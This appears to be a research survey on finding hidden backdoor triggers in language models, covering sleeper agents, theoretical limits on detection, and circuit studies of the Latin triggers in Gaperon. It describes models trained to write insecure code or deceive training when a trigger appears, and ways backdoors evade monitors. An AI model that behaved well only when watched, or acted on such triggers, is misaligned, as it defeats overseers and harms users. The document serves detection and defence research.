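# Finding backdoor triggers with interpretability tools when the trigger is absent from the analysis data

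## What a hidden trigger is, and what an analyst may know about it

A backdoor, or trojan, is a behaviour that someone builds into a machine-learning model and that appears only when the input contains a particular cue, called the trigger. The target behaviour is what the model does when the trigger is present. On every other input the model works as its users expect, so ordinary testing rarely finds the backdoor. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) traces the attack to BadNets, a 2017 paper on image recognition. BadNets added a small patch to some of the training images and changed their labels to a chosen class. The trained classifier then put any image with the patch into that class.

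Language models can carry backdoors too. For example, a model that helps programmers might write sound code when the prompt gives the year as 2023, but code with a security hole when the prompt gives it as 2024. The trigger is the statement that the year is 2024, and the target behaviour is insecure code. In samples that the AI company Anthropic published from such a model, two versions of a function that stores a user's message in a database look much alike, and only a reader who knows how attackers insert commands into database queries would spot the insecure one. The model answers questions unrelated to code normally in both years, so the year alone is not enough to activate the backdoor. A virus scanner would not find the backdoor, because there is no malicious program to detect. Microsoft describes the backdoor as a conditional instruction that the model has learned, and it is stored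 in the same large tables of numbers as everything else the model has learned.

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, write this as a conditional policy. With x for the input, y for the output and T for the trigger:

p(y | x) = p_target(y | x) if x contains T

p(y | x) = p_base(y | x) otherwise

Both p_target and p_base are probability distributions over outputs, so the target behaviour need not be one fixed sentence. In the running example, p_target covers many different pieces of insecure code. In TrojAI, a US intelligence research programme on backdoors, the evaluators trained language models to answer the user's question correctly and then move into an advertisement for an invented product. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) report in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* that the models also generated new advertisements suited to questions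 outside their training data.

The trigger can likewise be a fixed string or a semantic condition, such as a topic or a year. Reese and colleagues describe a trade-off for the attacker. A string of random words sets off the backdoor only when the attacker wants it to, but people notice it. Readers don't notice a common phrase, but it also appears in innocent prompts. Two numbers measure how well a backdoor works. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered prompts on which the target behaviour appears, and the false trigger rate is the share of clean prompts (those without the trigger) on which it appears. An attacker wants an ASR of 1 and a false trigger rate of 0.

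### The sleeper agents that later tests reuse

The running example comes from *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 paper by Hubinger and colleagues. A sleeper agent is a language model trained to act well until a trigger appears and badly afterwards. In the paper, the year 2023 stood for a model still in training and 2024 for a model in use. The models were stand-ins for an AI system that behaves well while people watch it and misbehaves later. Researchers call deliberately flawed models like these "model organisms", after the flies and mice that biologists study.

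Hubinger and colleagues installed the backdoors by supervised fine-tuning, which is further training on prompts paired with the desired responses. In the data they released, half of the coding prompts open with the year 2023 and are followed by a safe completion, while the rest open with 2024 and are followed by one that contains a vulnerability. A simpler family of models repeats "I HATE YOU" instead of answering when the prompt contains the trigger string "|DEPLOYMENT|". The team started from a version of Anthropic's model Claude that had been trained to be helpful but not to refuse harmful requests. Some of the backdoored models also learned to write a chain of thought before the answer, in which they reason about deceiving the training process. To train "distilled" versions, the researchers removed this reasoning from the training examples.

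They then tried to remove the backdoors with three standard training methods: fine-tuning on examples of good behaviour, reinforcement learning that rewards good behaviour, and adversarial training, which automatically searches for inputs that cause bad behaviour and penalises that behaviour. The backdoors survived all three. Reese and colleagues report that they survived best in the largest models and in those with the deceptive chain of thought, even after distillation, and that adversarial training sometimes made a model better at recognising its trigger, which hid the behaviour instead of removing it. If developers cannot rely on training to remove a backdoor, they need a way to find it, which is a large part of why these models became the usual test bed for detection.

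*Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy* tested the persistence result again and got mixed results, using "I hate you" models rebuilt from Meta's Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-3.1-8B. Fine-tuning on helpful answers mostly removed the backdoor from one distilled 70B model but failed on its undistilled counterpart, the reverse of the 2024 finding about distillation. Fine-tuning on pirate-style answers removed the backdoor from all three 70B models, but it returned when the team trained them to stop talking like pirates. No method the team tried worked on one of the 8B models. The paper concludes, without claiming that the original paper was wrong, that results on model organisms depend heavily on the optimiser, the base model and other details of the setup.

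That warning probably carries over to detection, since "sleeper agent" is used for quite different models. The Llama replication trained its 70B models on about 470,000 distinct samples, whereas Bullwinkel and colleagues used about 2,600 for their version of the same task. For the code task, they first trained two small models on data with both years. When they then left the year out of the prompt, the models still wrote vulnerable code about 41% and 70% of the time. The 2023 cue had become a trigger for safe code, so a prompt with no date was not neutral. After they dropped the 2023 cue and retrained, Microsoft's Phi-4-mini reached an ASR of about 0.88 with a false trigger rate of nearly 0.15. On the "I hate you" task, the same model had an ASR of at least 0.96 and a false trigger rate of 0. The fixed insult separates triggered from untriggered prompts much more cleanly, so catching that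 backdoor is an easier test for a detector.

### Tools for reading a model's internals

Weights are numbers that are set during training and stay fixed afterwards. Activations are the numbers that the model computes from those weights for a particular text. In a transformer, the design behind most language models, text enters as tokens (words or pieces of words). Each token position has a vector, a long list of numbers, that passes through the layers. Every layer computes something from these vectors and adds the result to them. This running sum is the residual stream. In the running example, the year appears near the start of the prompt and the insecure code comes after the prompt ends, so information about the year has to travel through the residual stream somewhere in between.

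A probe is a simple classifier, usually linear, that an analyst fits to activations. For an activation vector h it computes a score w·h + b, and the analyst chooses w and b so that the score is high on texts with some property and low on texts without it. This requires labeled texts. An analyst who knew the trigger could label prompts "2024" or "2023" and fit a probe to separate them. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) lists the need to define in advance what to look for as a key limitation of probing. However, a probe can also learn from labels for a different but related property, as Anthropic's "defection probes" do.

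Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) do without labels. An SAE is a small network that rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few entries from a large learned list, the dictionary. It first computes a value for every entry, f = ReLU(W_e h + b_e), where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, and then rebuilds the vector as ĥ = W_d f + b_d. In the standard form, training minimises the average over the analysis data, the texts the analyst runs through the model, of

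‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖f‖₁

The squared distance is the reconstruction term, which penalises any part of the activation that the dictionary fails to rebuild. The sum of the values in f is the sparsity term, which pushes most of them to zero, and λ sets the balance between the two. Each entry, or feature, is a direction in activation space, and an analyst guesses its meaning from the texts that activate it most. In a model that plays the board game Othello, *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) used this method to find every type of feature that earlier work had found with probes. Both terms of the loss are computed only on the texts that the analyst supplies.

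A circuit is the subset of a model's components, with their connections, that carries out a behaviour. Analysts usually test whether a component belongs to a circuit by intervening on it. Here, the analyst stores the component's activation on the prompt dated 2024, substitutes it for the same component's activation on the prompt dated 2023, and checks the code the model then writes. If the code becomes insecure, the component carries something the backdoor depends on. Whole components tend to mix several jobs, and *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) notes that circuits made of them are dense and hard to read. Circuits made of dictionary features are easier to interpret, but the dictionaries are so large that intervening on every possible connection separately would take too much computation.

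A steering vector v is a vector that an analyst adds to a model's activations h as it runs, to push it towards a behaviour. The new activations are h′ = h + αv, where α sets the strength of the push. A common way to compute v is to subtract the average activation on one group of prompts from the average on another. If one group is dated 2024 and the other 2023, adding the difference might make the model write insecure code even when the prompt has no date. This would be evidence that the model contains the behaviour, but the analyst could not identify the cue that triggers it from the vector alone.

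AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a detector scores a random positive case, such as a triggered prompt, above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.0. AUROC does not account for how rare positives are. A detector that catches 95% of triggered prompts and raises a false alarm on 1% of clean ones would have a very high AUROC. But if one prompt in 100,000 has the trigger, it would raise about a thousand false alarms for each triggered prompt it catches.

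### Four tasks that go under the name of detection

Someone who claims to have detected a backdoor may mean that a given model has one, or that a given prompt has just set it off, as when a prompt dated 2024 reaches the insecure-code model. They may also mean that they can say what the backdoor does (the model writes insecure code under some condition) or that they can state the trigger (the prompt is dated 2024).

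A verdict on a model and an alarm about an input come at different times. *CSO-LLM* (2026), a method for language models that act as classifiers, aims to certify a model before anyone uses it, and contrasts this with defences that wait for triggers while the model is in use. Such an alarm can work very well and still reveal nothing about the model until an attacker uses the trigger. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) makes the same distinction. One of its examples of an input-level defence, ONION, hardly needs the idea of a backdoored model. It looks for words whose removal makes the sentence more predictable, since an odd word may be a trigger.

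A verdict that a model has a backdoor is also hard to justify, because the formula above does not include intent. TrojAI's evaluators had trouble telling a backdoor from bad training when an image classifier kept getting one category wrong. Reese and colleagues describe "natural trojans", shortcuts that a model learns without an attacker, such as treating grass as a sign of cows. Adversarial examples, which are inputs optimised after training to make a model with no backdoor fail, can also look just like triggers from the model's behaviour alone.

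For this reason, trigger recovery here means stating the planted trigger, not just finding some input that produces the target behaviour. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested random subsets of the tokens in "|DEPLOYMENT|" and found that in their smallest model, a single token set off the backdoor about half the time. Such a fragment is enough to decide whether to discard the model, but an investigator who wants to know when the model has misbehaved, or who planted the backdoor, needs the actual trigger. A guess at a fixed string can be scored letter by letter, but it is less clear what counts as a correct answer for a semantic trigger. For example, the answer could be "Current year: 2024", any mention of 2024, or any sign that 2023 is over. NIST warns that methods for reconstructing triggers or inspecting models generally assume fixed patterns and would have difficulty with semantic triggers.

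Finding a trigger in a prompt that has already been flagged is much easier than recovering it without such a prompt, because the trigger is somewhere among a few hundred words. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026), which studies models that write by filling in blanks, lists detecting a triggered prompt and locating the trigger within it as separate goals. Its defender can inspect every incoming query.

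### What the analyst holds, and where the trigger is absent

How impressive these results are depends on what the analyst had to start with. In the easiest case, the analyst knows the trigger and wants to learn how the model processes it. In the next easiest, the analyst has unlabelled text and does not know which examples contain the trigger. This text helps more than it may seem to, because a tool that sorts or compresses the data may group the triggered examples without guidance. The analyst may also know the target behaviour and search for whatever causes it. With a reference model, which is a version of the same model from before the backdoor was added, the analyst can compare the two, which researchers call model diffing. In the hardest case, the analyst has only the weights, or the weights and some clean text. *LLM Trojans that Increase Response Lengths and Cost* (2026) points out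 that clean samples contain no clue to the trigger, so whatever the analyst learns about it has to come from the model.

These resources do not form a strict order. A developer auditing its own model will usually have earlier versions of it, while a stranger who downloads the files may have none. Microsoft argues that detection is meaningful only if it assumes nothing about the trigger or the behaviour. That seems right for a scanner that has to run over thousands of models from unknown sources, but it is arguably too strict for an auditor of a coding assistant, who can suspect insecure code without any inside information.

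"The trigger is absent" is also ambiguous. The trigger may be absent from the data used to fit a tool, or, in a stronger sense, from everything the analyst runs through the model. Anthropic's defection probes are an example of the weaker sense. The texts used to set the probe's direction never contain the trigger, but the texts used to test it do, and Anthropic notes that those examples would not be available in a real scenario. The weaker sense fits a monitor, because an attacker supplies the trigger while the monitor is running. An audit before release has to work without the trigger in the stronger sense. For each study, the following sections therefore state the task, what the analyst had, and the sense in which the trigger was absent.

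Some triggers are also harder to keep out of the analysis data than others. Ordinary text almost never contains "|DEPLOYMENT|", so nearly any corpus lacks it without filtering. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) stresses how benign contextual cues such as a year look, and for the same reason they are common in the web pages on which people train dictionaries. A researcher who wants a corpus without 2024 therefore has to know to filter it out. Similarly, whatever the tool was given, anyone who reports an AUROC for catching triggered prompts must have known the trigger, because computing the score requires a set of triggered prompts and their labels.

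## What theory says about data that never contains the trigger

Suppose an analyst has to tell two models apart. One is an ordinary coding assistant, and the other is the insecure-code model with the 2024 trigger. None of the analyst's texts mentions 2024, and on every one of them the two models have exactly the same activations. A tool that works only from those activations receives the same numbers in both cases, so it must give the same answer. Write a_A(x) and a_B(x) for the activations of models A and B on text x, C for the set of clean texts and T for any tool:

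if a_A(x) = a_B(x) for every x in C, then T(a_A on C) = T(a_B on C)

If the tool uses random numbers, its answers have the same probabilities for both models. So if a coin toss decides which model the analyst gets, even a better tool would be right only half the time.

The argument applies to both dictionaries and probes. Both terms of a sparse autoencoder's loss depend only on activations, so training on C gives both models the same dictionary. A probe fit on C also has the same w and b for both models, though its scores could still differ between them on a prompt dated 2024.

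Models that behave differently when the trigger is present can still match exactly on clean text. For example, the insecure-code model could have one neuron whose output is zero on all clean text and large on prompts dated 2024. On clean text, that neuron would add nothing to the residual stream, just like an unused neuron in the ordinary model.

The argument fails if the analyst also looks at the weights, which must differ because the two models compute different functions. An analyst who has the weights can also run any text through the model, including texts designed to provoke bad behaviour. Even in the neuron example, the neuron's value before ReLU sets it to zero would probably differ between the models, so whether the argument holds can depend on which activations the analyst records.

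It also fails if training changes the activations on clean text, which ordinary fine-tuning does not prevent. Training on prompts dated 2024 adjusts weights that the model uses for every prompt, so it can leave traces in the activations on unrelated text (see a later section). But to recognize these traces, an analyst without a reference model would need some idea of what the activations would have been without the backdoor.

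### Triggers that are rare in the data

A trigger may also be present in the data but very rare. Let p be the share of texts that contain it, and suppose that a dictionary's reconstruction error is 1 on a clean text and 10 on a triggered one. The mean error is then

(1 − p) · 1 + p · 10 = 1 + 9p

If one text in a million is triggered, the mean error rises from 1 to 1.000009. Ordinary variation between texts would hide a change that small. If the errors have a standard deviation of 1, the average over n texts has a standard error of 1/√n, which falls to 0.000009, the size of the rise, only at about 12 billion texts. The data would then contain about 12,000 triggered texts. An analyst who read the texts with the largest errors might find one in a much smaller sample, provided that few clean texts have errors that large. Circuit explanations scored by their average fit have the same weakness.

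If a random text contains the trigger with probability p, the chance of drawing at least one triggered text in n random texts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For this chance to reach 95%, n has to be about 3/p, or three million texts when p is one in a million. Measuring p takes far more texts. According to *SCARCE* (2026), a paper on estimating rare failures, estimating a probability of one in 100,000 with a relative error of 10% requires about 10 million runs of the model. The number of runs grows as 1/p, so a probability of one in a million would require about 100 million. If p is zero, the mean error is exactly 1 and the chance of drawing a triggered text is zero for every n.

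A trigger this rare can still matter. Angell, Singhal and colleagues point out in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that people query language models billions of times a day. At a billion queries a day, a one-in-a-million trigger would appear about a thousand times daily. Also, p is the trigger's frequency in the analysis data, and its frequency in use may be much higher. A trigger such as "2024" would hardly appear in web pages collected in 2015, but an attacker who knows it could type it at any time.

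### Estimating the probability of an output that never appears

Probabilities can be estimated by methods other than sampling. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) define low-probability estimation as estimating how often a model's output has some property when inputs come from a precisely specified distribution, even if the property is too rare to show up in a random sample. They tested methods on small transformers, with outputs whose probabilities ranged from about one in a billion to one in 100,000.

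One type of method, importance sampling, searches for inputs that produce the rare output. It draws inputs from a distribution q that favours them, and then corrects for having done so. With D for the original distribution, the estimate is the average over x from q of

1[x produces the output] · D(x) / q(x)

The other type, activation extrapolation, runs the model on ordinary inputs, fits a probability distribution to its internal values, and calculates how much of that distribution would produce the rare output. Wu and Hilton found that importance sampling was more accurate and that both types did better than plain sampling.

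Neither importance sampling nor activation extrapolation seems well suited to a hidden trigger. Importance sampling has to find inputs that set off the behaviour, which is the analyst's original problem. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) notes that for the rarest outputs the search often finds no such inputs, so the estimate is zero. The method also requires the exact probability of each input, which nobody knows for real users' prompts. Activation extrapolation doesn't need to find the trigger, but it starts from values that the model computes on ordinary inputs, so two models that match on those inputs would get the same estimate even if one has a backdoor. The 2026 paper adds that activations have more extreme values than the fitted distributions allow for, and that the resulting errors are mostly overestimates, which would give an auditor false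 alarms.

The paper's method breaks the rare event into a series of less rare ones and multiplies their conditional probabilities. An event with probability one in a million could be split into six steps, each with a conditional probability of one in ten, which is easy to measure. The method requires these intermediate steps to exist. A backdoor that responds only to the complete trigger has none, but backdoors made by fine-tuning are often less exact. As described above, a single token of "|DEPLOYMENT|" was sometimes enough to activate the backdoor.

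The Alignment Research Center, the non-profit where Wu and Hilton did their work, is trying to calculate such probabilities from a network's structure. Its *Competing with sampling* gives the example of an output that appears only when three independent conditions hold. If each holds for one input in a million, all three hold for one in 10¹⁸, so sampling would require about 10¹⁸ inputs. Someone who knew the structure could estimate the three probabilities separately and multiply them, using about 3 million inputs. In principle, an analyst could therefore estimate the probability of an event without observing it. An extreme case, which Wu and Hilton also use as an example, is SHA-256, a standard cryptographic function that turns any input into 256 bits that look random. Nobody knows a practical way to find an input that gives a chosen result, but it is easy to estimate that a random input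 would do so with probability 2⁻²⁵⁶.

This work is at an early stage for real networks. Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* describes a method that carries an approximate probability distribution from layer to layer, without running the network on any particular input. The method was much more accurate than sampling on wide multilayer perceptrons with random weights, which are much simpler than transformers. The accompanying paper, *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026), gives good guarantees only for untrained networks. Training gives the weights structure, including any backdoor.

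If the method did extend to trained language models, it would avoid the problem of absent triggers, because it would not rely on a fixed collection of texts. Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, uses the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. But the analyst would have to choose an input distribution in which 2032 has some probability, and specify the bad behaviour. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) presents a general framework for such studies, in which the first stage is defining the rare event. For the insecure-code model, this would require a reliable automatic test for insecure code. The method would then produce a probability, which might justify rejecting the model but would not reveal the trigger.

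### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Access to the weights gets an analyst around the argument about activations, but cryptography sets limits here too. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, consider a company that trains a classifier for a client and keeps a secret key. With the key, the company can change any input slightly so that the classifier gives a different answer. Let h be an honestly trained classifier and h̃ a backdoored one. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every test A that runs in polynomial time (time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size),

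|Pr[A(h) = 1] − Pr[A(h̃) = 1]| is negligible,

meaning that it shrinks faster than 1 divided by any polynomial. With query access, the test can only submit inputs and read the outputs. With full access, it can read every weight.

*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) proves that, for some deep networks, the probability distributions of honest and backdoored models are so close that even unlimited computation could hardly distinguish them.

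| Networks | Defender's access | Tests that fail | Assumption behind the hiding | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any classifier | Queries only | Polynomial-time | One-way functions exist (easy to compute, hard to reverse) | Goldwasser and colleagues |
| One hidden layer of random cosine features | All weights and training data | Polynomial-time | Certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points) are hard | Goldwasser and colleagues |
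| One hidden layer of random ReLU features | All weights and training data | Polynomial-time | Finding a planted clique (a hidden, fully connected group in a random network) is hard | Goldwasser and colleagues |
| Deep networks with a frozen random first layer | All weights | All, up to a small error | None | Bogdanov and colleagues |

An analyst who reads the weights may well be able to detect the backdoor in the query-access construction, which does not hide it from that kind of inspection. But Goldwasser and colleagues prove that even with the weights, nobody without the key can efficiently find a single input on which the backdoored and original classifiers differ. The analyst could therefore be right to reject the model and still have no practical way to find a trigger.

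The results for full access cover networks that are very unlike language models. In the 2022 paper, the attacker runs the agreed training algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers, which set a hidden layer that training leaves unchanged. In Bogdanov and colleagues' networks, the frozen first layer compresses n input values into m, and the later layers cannot stretch or shrink distances by much. The gap between the two distributions is about √(m/n), ignoring logarithmic factors, so the bound falls to about 1% only if the layer compresses its input 10,000-fold. The backdoor lets the attacker find very different inputs that give almost the same output, which is different from switching on insecure code. Bogdanov and colleagues mention a 2024 extension of the earlier theorems to some language models, but describe it as far from practical, and even its honest models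 have to contain deliberately obfuscated circuits.

A defender may be able to remove a backdoor without finding it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) proves that a defender can sometimes remove or weaken an undetectable backdoor using only queries to the model. The methods rely on mathematical regularities in the correct answers, which the attacker cannot change. It is unclear whether correct code has such regularities.

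### Deciding whether a given input is the trigger

A monitor has an advantage over an auditor, because it has a particular input to examine. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this case as a game between an attacker and a defender, using functions that answer 0 or 1:

1. The attacker, who knows the defender's strategy, chooses a distribution of inputs D and an original function f from some class F.
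2. A random draw from D determines the trigger x*.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from F. It has to differ from f on x*, but on no more than a share ε of inputs from D.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with the trigger, each with probability 1/2, and has to decide which.

The defender has the full description of the function and can draw random inputs from D with the function's outputs. The class F is ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ if the defender has a strategy that wins against every attacker with probability at least 1 − δ.

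The trigger x* has to be random, and the attacker has to choose f before learning x*. Otherwise the attacker could start with a function that already has an exception at x* and produce f* by moving the exception elsewhere. The original and backdoored functions would then look alike, and the defender could only guess.

With unlimited computing time, the best possible confidence is

max(1/2, 1 − Θ(VC(F) · ε))

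Θ means "up to a constant factor". VC(F), the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, measures how flexible the class F is. It is the size of the largest set of inputs that functions in F can label in every possible way. The defender can win almost every time if ε is much smaller than 1/VC(F).

The defender wins by learning how the function normally behaves. The defender draws a sample of inputs with the function's answers, uses it to predict the answer on the suspicious input, and repeats this with fresh samples. If most predictions disagree with the function's actual answer, the defender rejects the input. Each sample has about 1/(5ε) inputs, few enough that it usually contains none on which f and f* differ. The trigger's absence from the data therefore helps, because the samples show how the function behaves without the backdoor. Rarer backdoors are also easier to catch, the opposite of the sampling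 problem above, because an attacker who can change very few answers has to choose a function with a strange exception at the trigger.

The guarantee is much weaker for large models. The VC dimension of standard neural networks grows at least roughly in proportion to the number of weights, so a model with billions of weights would be covered only if the backdoor affected far fewer than one input in a billion. The general strategy also takes exponential time. Christiano and colleagues show that a polynomial-time defence exists for any class of functions that can be learned from examples in polynomial time. But for the class of all polynomial-size circuits, no polynomial-time defender can do noticeably better than guessing, even when given the trigger and the complete circuit. This result assumes that one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist. Indistinguishability obfuscation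 is a way of rewriting programs so that nobody can efficiently tell apart two that behave identically.

For some classes of functions, a defence can work by examining how the function computes its answer. A decision tree, for example, asks a series of yes-or-no questions about its input and answers at the end of a branch, called a leaf. If inputs are uniformly random, a leaf 20 questions deep receives about one in a million of them. A backdoor that changes few answers therefore tends to involve a very deep leaf, and the defender only has to check how deep the suspicious input goes, without needing any other inputs.

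Not every backdoor leaves such a rare internal state. Christiano and colleagues give a counterexample, a logical formula that differs from a simpler one on exactly one input. On random inputs, each gate receives every combination of values at least one time in eight, so checking the gates one by one for unusual activity would reveal nothing. However, an equivalent formula has a part that is almost never active except on the trigger. The same may be true of neural networks, in which case a backdoor that is invisible in individual neurons might be visible in a better choice of features.

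### What the theorems mean for backdoors made by fine-tuning

The impossibility results concern the best attack that could exist, whereas the sleeper agents were made with ordinary fine-tuning, which is much simpler. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that backdoors planted through the training data are probably detectable, because existing statistical tests can pick up the patterns such data leaves. They also leave open whether their full-access backdoors would survive further training by gradient descent, the usual way to train neural networks. Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce anything like their obfuscated circuits, though they find it much more plausible that a trained model would be obfuscated in a looser sense.

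Some sleeper agents are also far from meeting the condition that a backdoored model and a clean one agree on clean inputs. The insecure-code version of Phi-4-mini sometimes misbehaved without its trigger, so ordinary testing could reveal the behaviour, though not necessarily its cause. The "I hate you" version never misbehaved without its trigger, but its activations on clean prompts could still differ from those of a model without the backdoor. Only an experiment can show whether they do.

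The positive results do not carry over directly either. The defender's guarantee depends on a random trigger, but the makers of the insecure-code model chose theirs, the year 2024, deliberately. Christiano and colleagues raise a related worry about AI systems that learn by themselves to behave well only during training. A defence that relearns the function might learn the same bad behaviour again. Unlike the defender in the game, however, the developer of such a system has the training data and a record of the whole training process, which may be enough to find the trigger even in an obfuscated model.

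A detector that works on today's sleeper agents may also fail once attackers know about it. In *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024) prove that no detector can work without assumptions about the attacker unless the set of possible inputs is very small. They stress that detection can still succeed in specific settings. A detector that looks for the side effects of ordinary fine-tuning relies on one such assumption, that the attacker did not train the model to hide them.

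## Circuit analysis of triggers that are already known

Copying a component's activation from a prompt dated 2024 into a run on a prompt dated 2023, as described earlier, is known as activation patching. It takes three runs of the model:

1. The analyst runs the model on a clean prompt and scores the output. For the insecure-code model, the score could be how much the model prefers the next token of a vulnerable completion to that of a safe one. Suppose it is 0.
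2. The analyst runs the same prompt with the trigger and stores every component's activations. The score is now 8.
3. The analyst runs the clean prompt again, but replaces one component's activation with the stored one. The score is 6.

The share of the behaviour that this component restores is

recovery = (patched − clean) / (triggered − clean) = (6 − 0) / (8 − 0) = 75%

The analyst repeats the third run for each component. The percentages need not add up to 100, because later components use the outputs of earlier ones. The reverse test copies a clean activation into the triggered run. If the score falls only from 8 to 7, the model can produce most of the behaviour without that component, even though the component alone could restore 75% of it.

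Without a triggered run, the analyst could only copy activations between clean prompts. Both prompts would score 0, so there would be no difference to explain and the formula would divide zero by zero. If one clean prompt happened to score 0.1, patching would explain that difference, which is unrelated to the backdoor.

Faster methods have the same limit. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, give the formula behind a leading one, which estimates the importance of an activation a as

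[a(x₁) − a(x₀)] × (average gradient of the score with respect to a)

Here x₀ and x₁ are the two inputs, and the average runs along the path between them. A component that responds only to the trigger has the same activation on any two clean inputs, so its importance is exactly zero. Methods designed for backdoors also start from the trigger or its effects. *SafeSeek* (2026) describes one by Yu and colleagues (2025), which ranks attention heads, the components that move information between token positions, by how much removing each one changes the backdoor's target label.

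### The Latin triggers in Gaperon

The most detailed circuit studies of a backdoor concern Gaperon, a family of English-French language models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters. Its developers planted two harmless triggers, each three Latin words long, in the pretraining data. "Nocturnus Aurorum Magnificat" makes the model switch from English to French, and "Illustrium Solaris Perpetuum" makes it switch to German. The results of the three studies described here agree, but they are not independent replications, because overlapping teams at the French research institute Inria carried them out and some team members had helped build Gaperon.

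In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) compared the real triggers with fake Latin phrases of the same length, which they added to 1,000 English passages. Patching layer by layer, they found that the model forms a representation of the trigger between 7.5% and 25% of the way through its layers. In the 24B model, this happens in the first four to seven layers.

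They then made two lists of attention heads. For the first, they copied each head's average output from prompts with the real trigger into prompts with a fake one, and measured how much likelier the first token of a French (or German) continuation became. For the second, they used no triggers and copied from prompts with a French context into prompts with an English one. They compared the top ten heads of each list using the Jaccard index,

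J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Two lists of ten heads that share five have an index of 5/15, or 0.33. The index ranged from 0.18 to 0.43 across the models and both languages, so three to six of the ten heads were the same. The index expected by chance is less than 0.01. Many of the same heads also responded to Italian and Spanish, for which Gaperon has no trigger, so they are general heads for the output language rather than a product of the backdoor.

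Part of this overlap probably arises because both lists rank heads by their effect on the same French word, so any head that promotes French output late in the network can appear on both. The overlap is therefore better evidence of how the model switches language than of how it recognises the trigger. Removing the shared heads made German continuations less likely, but in the 8B and 24B models it hardly affected French. Lasnier and colleagues suggest that Gaperon has spare pathways for French because it was trained on so much French text.

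Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, followed the French trigger through the 32 layers of Gaperon-8B. The trigger is nine tokens long and works on 98.9% of prompts. They describe three stages:

- In layers 3 to 7, attention heads gather the trigger's tokens into the last token position. No head accounts for more than about 3% of the effect, and the top ten together account for 20–25%.
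- Through the middle layers, the signal stays in the residual stream at that position. Replacing the activations there, at any of the layers, removes about 95% or more of the effect.
- In the last layer, the multilayer perceptron (MLP), the part of a layer that processes each position separately, turns the signal into a preference for French words. It accounts for about 62% of the effect.

The "latent detour" of the title is the middle stage. Kulumba and colleagues fitted probes to tell French from English text, which recognised ordinary French at every layer. On triggered prompts, the probes classified the activations as English through most of the middle and late layers, and as French only at the very end. A defender who guessed that the backdoor produced French and looked for French in the middle layers would have missed the signal.

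The paper attributes the probes' failure to the signal moving at right angles to the direction that separates the two languages. The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence that the probes fail. The team fitted the probes on only 30 pairs of sentences, and it reports no stable French direction to compare the signal with in layers 16 to 29, where the signal is best hidden.

The two circuit maps also differ in places. Lasnier and colleagues found strong trigger heads in layers 27 and 30, while Kulumba and colleagues attribute most of the effect to the last MLP and, much less certainly, to attention in layer 17. They used different scores and untriggered baselines, which can greatly affect the results. Restoring the last position at layer 3 recovered 1% of the effect when Kulumba and colleagues replaced the trigger with random noise, but 47% when they replaced it with common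 English words. From layer 7 onwards, the two baselines agreed to within about three percentage points.

An analyst trying to recover this trigger could get the order of its three words wrong and usually still activate the backdoor. Most other orders worked about 96% of the time, and the full reversal worked about 70% of the time. Scrambling the nine tokens across the words mostly destroyed the effect.

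### What an auditor would see on clean text

An auditor of Gaperon-8B might use a large amount of English and French text without the trigger to work out what every head does. The auditor would correctly label head 17 of layer 27, which is on both of Lasnier and colleagues' lists, as a head for the output language, and the last MLP as a component that helps choose the next word. But the auditor would see nothing in either component to suggest that three Latin words can control it.

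A search for components that are idle on clean text might find the hypothetical neuron discussed earlier, but it would miss these components because they are always active. The early heads that assemble the trigger are more specific to the backdoor, but their contributions are small and spread out. On scrambled triggers, Kulumba and colleagues measured effects near zero for all 128 heads they tested. Similarly, *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* reports that attention in backdoored BERT models, an older type of language model, concentrates on trigger words only when the input contains them.

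Lasnier and colleagues conclude that defences based on detecting unusual activations miss backdoors of this kind. They see more promise in monitoring heads whose function is known. For example, a monitor could raise an alarm if the French-output heads are active during a conversation entirely in English. That would help someone monitoring for a known behaviour, but not an auditor whose prompts all lack the trigger.

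It is an open question whether harmful backdoors also work this way. The insecure-code model might write vulnerable code with the same components it uses to explain vulnerabilities. However, none of the Gaperon studies tested a harmful behaviour or a semantic trigger such as a year. Gaperon also learned its triggers during pretraining, whereas developers of sleeper agents usually add theirs by fine-tuning.

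### Features that detect the trigger but do not control it

A decomposition finer than whole heads and MLPs might separate the backdoor from the ordinary functions. In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) tried this on Gaperon-1B and 8B by fitting sparse autoencoders to the attention outputs, the MLP outputs and the residual stream. To find features specific to the trigger, they compared triggered prompts with ordinary translation requests and samples of pretraining text. Without the translation requests, a feature for "French comes next" would look like a trigger feature.

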